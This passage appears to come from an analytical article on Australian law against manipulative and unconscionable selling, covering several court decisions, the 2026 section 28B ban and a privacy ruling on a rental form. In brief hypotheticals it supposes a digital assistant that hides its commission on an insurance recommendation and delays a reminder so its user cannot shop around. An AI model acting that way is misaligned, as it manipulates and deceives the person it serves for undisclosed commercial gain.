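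Manwaring accepts that this makes the ban flexible and that nothing in its wording excludes new technology. But she objects that a test case takes years and rarely produces a principle that a different kind of business could apply to itself. Meanwhile, the firms that use the practice become harder to regulate, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Judges have also treated "normal business practice" as a reason not to condemn conduct, so if regulators leave a practice alone for long enough, firms may be able to defend it as normal.

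Manwaring doesn't think guidance solves the problem. She cites a study by the American legal scholar Nathan Cortez indicating that guidance can become entrenched as a weak default if rules or enforcement don't follow. Secrecy adds to the delay, because a buyer who doesn't know what the seller inferred about her will probably blame herself for a foolish purchase and see nothing to complain to a regulator about.

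Vagueness has some advantages, though. Few legislators would have thought to ban truthful but low offers aimed at inexperienced shareholders before National Exchange made them. A precise list of banned techniques would also go out of date faster than a general standard. Manwaring's argument is stronger as a case for adding clearer rules to section 21 than for replacing it.

### What courts have decided since

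The first major decision after her paper went against the regulator. Lindsay Kobelt ran a store in remote South Australia and sold food, fuel and second-hand cars on credit, almost entirely to Anangu customers, Aboriginal people from two remote communities. He kept their debit cards and PINs as security. When their wages or welfare payments arrived, he withdrew nearly everything, put at least half towards their debts and held the rest for their future purchases. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Lindsay Kobelt* (2019), a majority of the High Court of Australia found that this was not unconscionable, because the customers understood the basic elements of the system and accepted it voluntarily, and Kobelt had not exploited their vulnerability.

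The judges split four to three. Chan argues that the majority gave too much weight to a choice made by people who had few other sources of credit. The majority's reasoning could weaken a case about manipulation, because Salil also knew what he was buying and chose to buy it. But the majority thought Kobelt's system brought real benefits, such as food between paydays and some protection from relatives' demands for money. A seller who times an offer for when a customer's willpower is low would struggle to show a comparable benefit.

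*Kobelt* also left the standard unclear. One majority judge endorsed the test of moral obloquy, while another, Justice Gageler, wrote that he regretted "having mentioned" the phrase in an earlier case.

The Full Federal Court limited the effect of *Kobelt* two years later. Quantum Housing had pressured investors in a rental housing scheme to replace their property managers with ones it approved, without disclosing its commercial links to those managers. Quantum admitted acting unconscionably, but the trial judge disagreed because he read *Kobelt* as requiring the exploitation of vulnerable people. The appeal judges held unanimously that such exploitation is common in these cases but not necessary, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 295* (2021) explains. They also confirmed that *National Exchange* is still good law.

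This is probably the most helpful development for Manwaring's argument. A regulator acting for Jessica wouldn't have to show that she was vulnerable, or that the seller had made her so. The facts are also useful, since an assistant that recommends an insurance policy without revealing its commission does something similar to what Quantum did. However, Quantum also made false statements, and JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight* notes that the High Court has not yet settled whether a special disadvantage is necessary.

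In *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), better known as *Productivity Partners* after the operator of Captain Cook College, all seven judges of the High Court of Australia found the college's enrolment system unconscionable. The college offered online diplomas that students paid for with government loans. It knew that some people were enrolling unwittingly or were unsuited to the courses, partly because of misconduct by its recruiting agents, but in September 2015 it removed two controls that had reduced the problem. About 5,500 people ended up with debts totalling more than $60 million, and around 86% of them never logged in to their course, according to the ACCC's *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties*. The Federal Court later ordered the college to pay $20 million for the unconscionable system.

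The decision gives a regulator a way to challenge online choice architecture, because it treats the design of a sign-up process as conduct in its own right. A company that removed a confirmation step knowing that customers would buy by mistake could face a similar argument. But the harm would have to be serious, and few online shops leave most of their customers with thousands of dollars of debt for something they never use.

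The largest of these penalties was for old-fashioned selling. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered the telecommunications company Optus to pay $100 million. Staff at 16 stores had pressured more than 400 people, many of them vulnerable, to buy phones and contracts they didn't want or couldn't afford. Some had no Optus coverage where they lived, according to the ACCC's *Federal Court orders Optus to pay $100m penalty for unconscionable conduct*. Optus admitted the breach, so the court didn't have to decide difficult questions about the limits of section 21.

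None of these four decisions concerned personalised digital targeting. Captain Cook College came closest because it taught online, but its fault was a lack of checks rather than profiling. *National Exchange*, a case about letters to shareholders, is still a better guide to how a court might treat Manwaring's scenarios than any later decision.

Manwaring's prediction that test cases would be slow has held up. The ACCC sued Captain Cook College in November 2018, three years after the conduct, and the High Court didn't rule until August 2024. By then the college had been out of business for more than seven years, and the government had long since replaced the loan program. The Optus case took less than a year from filing to penalty, but only because Optus didn't fight it. The selling had gone on for four years. That investigation began with a referral from the industry ombudsman. The customers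 knew they had phones they couldn't use, and many had a carer or financial counsellor to help them complain. Someone whose digital assistant overcharged her for flowers without her noticing would have much less to report.

### Can subtle influence offend conscience?

New Zealand copied the Australian ban in a law that took effect in August 2022. Chan argued that this was a mistake, partly because the ban would be hard to apply to digital practices. One of the article's examples is health apps that work out when a user needs a "confidence boost" and send a commercial message then. Such a message doesn't mislead the user or put obvious pressure on him, so a court looking for serious wrongdoing may not find any. Chan cites Mik, who thought technological influence was too subtle for the doctrine, and Manwaring, who pointed out that society has no clear norms about these practices for a court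 to apply.

Chan adds that conscience is a crude standard for algorithms, which have no concept of morality. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a company chooses its algorithm's objective and can be judged on that choice. The High Court has since judged a college in a similar way, by the process it designed.

The point about missing norms is better, but a 2025 appeal in a dispute between Mercedes-Benz and its dealers weakens it. The dealers wanted the court to find and apply accepted community standards. The judges said the relevant standards are the ones that sections 21 and 22 already recognise, in a passage reproduced by Hearsay, a journal for Queensland barristers. On that view, a regulator needn't wait for the public to form an opinion about targeted doughnut offers, because the statute already lists unfair tactics and good faith. It is unclear how much certainty this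 adds. In *Productivity Partners*, Justice Edelman repeated a remark that unconscionability is about as useful a category as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist.

The high threshold is still the main obstacle. Justice Gordon has said that denouncing conduct as unconscionable is a "serious step", and a judge may hesitate to take it over a box of doughnuts or an extra $50 for flowers, even if the seller does the same thing to a million people. A court seems most likely to find unconscionable conduct in the doll example, because the target is a child who can't tell that she is hearing an advertisement.

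## What did Manwaring propose, and does Australia's 2026 law do it?

Manwaring proposed a general ban on unfair conduct, along with ways for a regulator to find out about new sales techniques and respond to them quickly. In July 2026 Parliament passed a general ban that covers some conduct the older law missed, but it gave the regulator hardly any of the tools she thought such a ban would need.

### Secrecy

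The older bans do little for a buyer who never learns that a seller has manipulated her. Manwaring describes this problem in the UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2022), which she wrote as a member of that technology and law research community. Companies run many experiments on how customers respond to different prompts, but they usually keep the details confidential because publicity might make the techniques less effective or provoke a backlash. A buyer who is unaware of the manipulation blames only herself. Manwaring warned that profiling and connected devices might lead to "a mass inability to know our own minds".

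Manwaring doubts that requiring sellers to tell customers what they are doing would achieve much, because some tactics may work even on people who know about them. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is consistent with her view, since labels and a warning made little difference to how often the persuasive chatbot succeeded.

Consent can also fail to protect consumers. Australia has special rules for door-to-door selling because a salesperson on the doorstep can make an otherwise capable person vulnerable, and agreeing to buy doesn't remove that vulnerability. Manwaring thinks some forms of behavioural advertising may need similar rules.

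She would still require disclosure, but to a regulator. Companies would report what data they use, what they infer from it, and any behavioural research they have carried out, commissioned or used, including the results. The regulator would keep the reports confidential to protect trade secrets. Unlike a customer, it would have the expertise to judge a practice and the power to act on it.

### Too general or too specific

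Manwaring's example of a narrow law is the DETOUR Bill, a bipartisan proposal then before the US Congress. It would have required large online companies to tell users and the public about research meant to increase engagement or sales, and to set up independent boards to oversee it. She liked the disclosure rule but doubted that consumers could act on what they learned. She also feared that boards paid by the companies would amount to "ethics-washing".

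The bill would also have banned user interfaces that impair people's autonomy or decisions when companies seek their consent or data. Manwaring thought the ban might work for website menus but could miss a connected device that acts on the time of day or a person's location or blood sugar. The ban might also miss a system that relies on several companies and interfaces, as the wrinkle cream sale does.

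A general ban, by contrast, leaves businesses waiting for test cases, and it can force judges to stretch old principles to cover practices they were never meant for. In UNSW Allens Hub's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), a joint submission to the Treasury, Manwaring called the ban on unconscionable conduct the greatest example of this in Australian consumer law.

Her scheme, which she set out in 2022 and repeated in 2023, combines the two approaches:

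- a general ban, with a list of specific unfair practices;
- power for a regulator to stop a practice while reviewing it, and to make rules that update the list;
- funded panels of experts to assess new technologies;
- compulsory disclosure of corporate practices.

These parts are meant to work together. If a company reported a new technique, a panel could assess its effects, and the regulator could halt it and add it to the list without waiting for Parliament. Manwaring compares the stop power to one held by Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), over companies raising money from investors. The panels would do work similar to that of the former US Office of Technology Assessment. She also suggests considering whether commercial experiments on consumers should go through the same ethics review as university research on people.

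The scheme would give a regulator considerable power, and neither submission explains how often companies would have to report or how they could challenge a stop order. But Manwaring didn't want to ban all manipulation. In 2023 she wrote that sellers have always tried to influence buyers and that a very broad ban would be unrealistic. She asked which practices do the most harm, such as personalising prices, targeting known weaknesses or creating new ones. She also asked whether society agrees that sellers should never exploit certain biases. She thought the most urgent cases involved children, people with disabilities or addictions, and other vulnerable groups.

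### What section 28B prohibits

The ACCC had argued for years that some harmful practices were neither misleading nor unconscionable. After two rounds of consultation, the government published a draft law in February 2026 and introduced a bill in April. Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026) reports that both houses had passed the bill without amendment by 2 July. The bill's general ban, section 28B of the Australian Consumer Law, applies to conduct from 1 July 2027.

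Lane, Rajagopalan and Lee (2026), in *Australian Consumer Law update*, set out the wording. A business engages in an unfair trading practice if its conduct, in connection with supplying or offering goods or services to a consumer, meets both of these tests:

- It manipulates the consumer or "unreasonably" distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, or is likely to do either.
- It causes the consumer detriment, "whether financial or otherwise", or is likely to.

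The section lists examples of conduct that may qualify. A business might impede a consumer's legal rights, fail to disclose material information, or disclose it in a confusing, untimely or overwhelming way. It might also create an environment, including through screen design, that obstructs a consumer's decision or puts unreasonable pressure on them.

The Act doesn't define "manipulate". The government's explanatory memorandum describes it as "wrongful interference" that changes what a consumer does or decides, against their interests. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that this may include exploiting common biases, and that the business needn't be dishonest. But the memorandum excludes "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted marketing or sales practices". Detriment can include wasted time, frustration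 or reduced choice.

The maximum penalty for a company is the greater of $100 million and three times the benefit it gained. If a court can't work out the benefit, the second figure is 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. An individual faces a penalty of up to $2.5 million, and a court can disqualify them from managing companies.

The February draft, the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), applied only to businesses that "unreasonably" manipulated consumers. The government dropped "unreasonably" for manipulation but kept it for distortion. It also added the reference to digital design and expanded the example about poor disclosure (Hunter and Ta, 2026, *‘Don’t be a jerk laws’ introduced into Parliament*).

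Dropping "unreasonably" may change less than it seems to, because the memorandum still excludes reasonable sales practices. The exception for "generally accepted" practices is more worrying because Manwaring warns that neglected practices come to seem normal. If courts follow the memorandum, a company could argue that its targeting is lawful because the whole industry does it. But courts could reject this argument, since the memorandum doesn't bind them as the Act's own words do.

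### How much of her scheme became law?

Parliament adopted the general ban and a list of examples, but its list differs from Manwaring's, which would have included attempts to exploit or create a particular vulnerability. None of the Act's examples mentions vulnerability, profiling or personal data. The listed conduct is also only potentially unfair, so a regulator must still prove detriment and either manipulation or distortion.

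The Act has no quick way to update these examples. It allows the government to make regulations about subscription contracts and transaction charges, partly to "future proof" those rules, but the powers that the Parliamentary Library describes don't extend to section 28B. That section seems to need them more, because techniques for profiling customers change much faster than gym memberships and booking fees do. The minister must arrange a review of the new law within two years of its start, but adding an example would probably still require an amendment.

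The ACCC will enforce the ban with its existing powers. It can issue infringement notices and ask a court for penalties or an injunction, but the Act doesn't let it halt a practice while reviewing it. Nor does the Act create technology panels or require companies to report their behavioural research. Its new disclosure duties cover what businesses tell customers about prices and subscriptions. These may well help people avoid hidden fees, but they don't require companies to tell the ACCC how they decide when to message a consumer, such as when he is tired.

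The Act comes closer to some of Manwaring's other proposals. In 2023, she and Mark Brady, a law lecturer at Charles Darwin University, asked for penalties against directors and others knowingly involved in serious and repeated cases. The Act provides for penalties against individuals. She also wanted a well-resourced regulator. According to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026), the government has given the ACCC an extra $67.7 million over four years to enforce competition and consumer law, as well as funding for guidance on the new rules.

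The government argues that a ban based on a general principle is flexible enough to cover "new and emerging" practices (Australian Treasury, 2025). Manwaring would agree that it is flexible, but the test cases needed to settle its limits can't begin until July 2027.

### The doughnuts, the flowers and the insurance

Section 28B improves Salil's position because manipulation doesn't require a false belief. The section refers to "the consumer" rather than a reasonable consumer, so a court could take into account that Salil was tired and diabetic. The harm to his health would probably count as detriment even though the doughnuts were cheap.

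The ACCC would have difficulty proving that the shop wrongfully interfered with the diabetic man's decision. An offer that software timed for when he was least able to resist could look identical to one sent to every passer-by, so the ACCC would need evidence of how the shop chose the time and the recipient. The compulsory reports that Manwaring proposed might have provided that evidence.

A campaign with effects as small as those in the beauty campaign by Matz and colleagues isn't likely to change any particular woman's decision, but if the effect is real, it will almost certainly change somebody's. Section 28B prohibits conduct likely to manipulate "the consumer", and courts will have to decide whether that means each person or anyone in the audience. If it means each person, mass targeting may escape the ban even when it is profitable.

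Section 28B is harder to apply to the flowers. The Parliamentary Library notes that the Act neither bans personalised pricing nor requires sellers to reveal it, so the section applies only if such pricing meets the general tests. Jessica's extra $50 is clearly a detriment. But she already wanted to buy flowers and the florist didn't cause her hurry, so it may have exploited her situation without manipulating her decision.

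A regulator's best argument would probably be that the florist failed to disclose material information by not giving the reason for the price. Section 28B makes silence riskier than it is under the ban on misleading conduct, though a court might decide that a seller needn't explain its prices. The case would be much stronger if Max, the digital assistant, had deliberately delayed the birthday reminder until Jessica had no time to shop around, because the delay would have interfered with her decision.

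In the wrinkle cream example, section 28B has an advantage over the DETOUR Bill because it covers the whole environment in which a consumer makes a decision, so it can apply to a hairbrush or a billboard as well as a screen. But if one company detects Jessica's worry, another shows her the billboard and a third sends her the discount, the ACCC must still work out whose conduct manipulated her.

The ban doesn't cover Max's insurance recommendation because it excludes financial products and services. Mallesons explains that Parliament put the ban in the Australian Consumer Law but not in the ASIC Act, which has equivalent protections for customers of financial businesses. The existing rules on misleading conduct may still cover Max's advice, but they don't cover steering that creates no false belief.

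Banks and insurers had warned that a new ban would duplicate the many rules they already follow. The government consulted until 10 July 2026 on extending the ban to financial services, and said it was working with the states and ASIC on closer alignment. Excluding financial services is hard to justify from the consumer's point of view, because an assistant may sell flowers and insurance in the same conversation, and bad advice about insurance can cost far more.

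### Persuasion and manipulation

Marketers object that the ban doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. *Unfair Trading Practices Bill 2026*, by the marketing association ADMA, warned that the bill was broad and lacked clear thresholds, so it could catch everyday marketing. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, supported the aim of stopping digital manipulation but criticised the drafting. It feared that courts might later condemn common practices, such as sending urgent messages or improving a website's design, and wanted only material financial loss to count as detriment.

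DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026) gives the example of a notice showing how much stock remains. A shop may use one to report its stock, but it could break the law if it uses one to create a false sense of urgency. This example is fairly easy to classify because the urgency is false, and the older ban on misleading conduct would often cover it. A true notice that a shop shows only to customers who tend to panic would be much harder.

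The marketers' concern about uncertainty is reasonable, and Manwaring makes a similar complaint about general bans. She would address it by adding clearer examples and a way to update them. Limiting detriment to financial loss would instead exclude some of the harms that concern her most.

The Treasury's 2024 consultation paper gave an example of a gap in the law. A business may leave out information that matters to a buyer without misleading her in the legal sense or behaving badly enough for its conduct to be unconscionable. A committee of the Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, questioned whether there was any gap.

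Consumer groups supported a ban but wanted a stronger one. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *An Unfair Trading Prohibition means Australians will not be tricked or trapped* welcomed the bill as following the UK, the European Union, the United States and Singapore. Earlier, the centre and several other groups had said the February draft lacked a plain statement that businesses must not act unfairly, relied too heavily on disclosure and contained too few examples. The centre separately asked the government to add rules on personalised pricing, or at least say when it would consider them.

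### The rental application form

The privacy regulator ruled on manipulative design before Parliament passed the Act. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (2026), Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind examined the 2Apply rental form, which had processed more than 8.5 million applications by March 2025. She found that for five years the form's operator had collected information it didn't reasonably need and had used unfair means to get it.

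The investigation was the first in which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) considered online choice architecture. OAIC's *Renttech platforms must stop unfair and excessive personal information collection* identifies three techniques. "Confirmshaming" uses emotive language to make people feel guilty or embarrassed about refusing. Biased framing exaggerates the benefits or drawbacks of a choice. Bundled consent combines several uses of a person's information into one request for consent.

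For example, agents could add a note telling applicants that the requested documents would "help speed up your application process". Applicants who couldn't provide something had to tick a box and explain why. Kind judged these techniques in the context of a housing shortage. Similar wording on a shop's loyalty card form would put much less pressure on people, because they could walk away.

Kind gave the operator 60 days to stop collecting certain details, including gender, student status, citizenship and visa expiry dates. The operator also had to pay an independent reviewer to examine the form's design and its policies on keeping data. Manwaring's concern about boards paid by the companies they review applies here, but the operator must give the OAIC the reviewer's report and explain any recommendation it rejects.

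In her 2022 submission, Manwaring urged Parliament to encourage companies to collect less data, and the orders put that idea into practice. A company that knows less about people has less information it can use to exploit them. But the case was easier to investigate than most of her scenarios because the pressure was visible on the form.

The ruling, which the operator is challenging, imposed no fine. The consumer organisation CHOICE reports in *Rent platform 2Apply ordered to stop demanding excessive personal info from renters* that the OAIC can itself issue fines of up to $66,000. From July 2027, similar designs could also breach section 28B, which carries far higher penalties. Thompson, Hick and colleagues include confirmshaming among the tactics the section may cover in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*.
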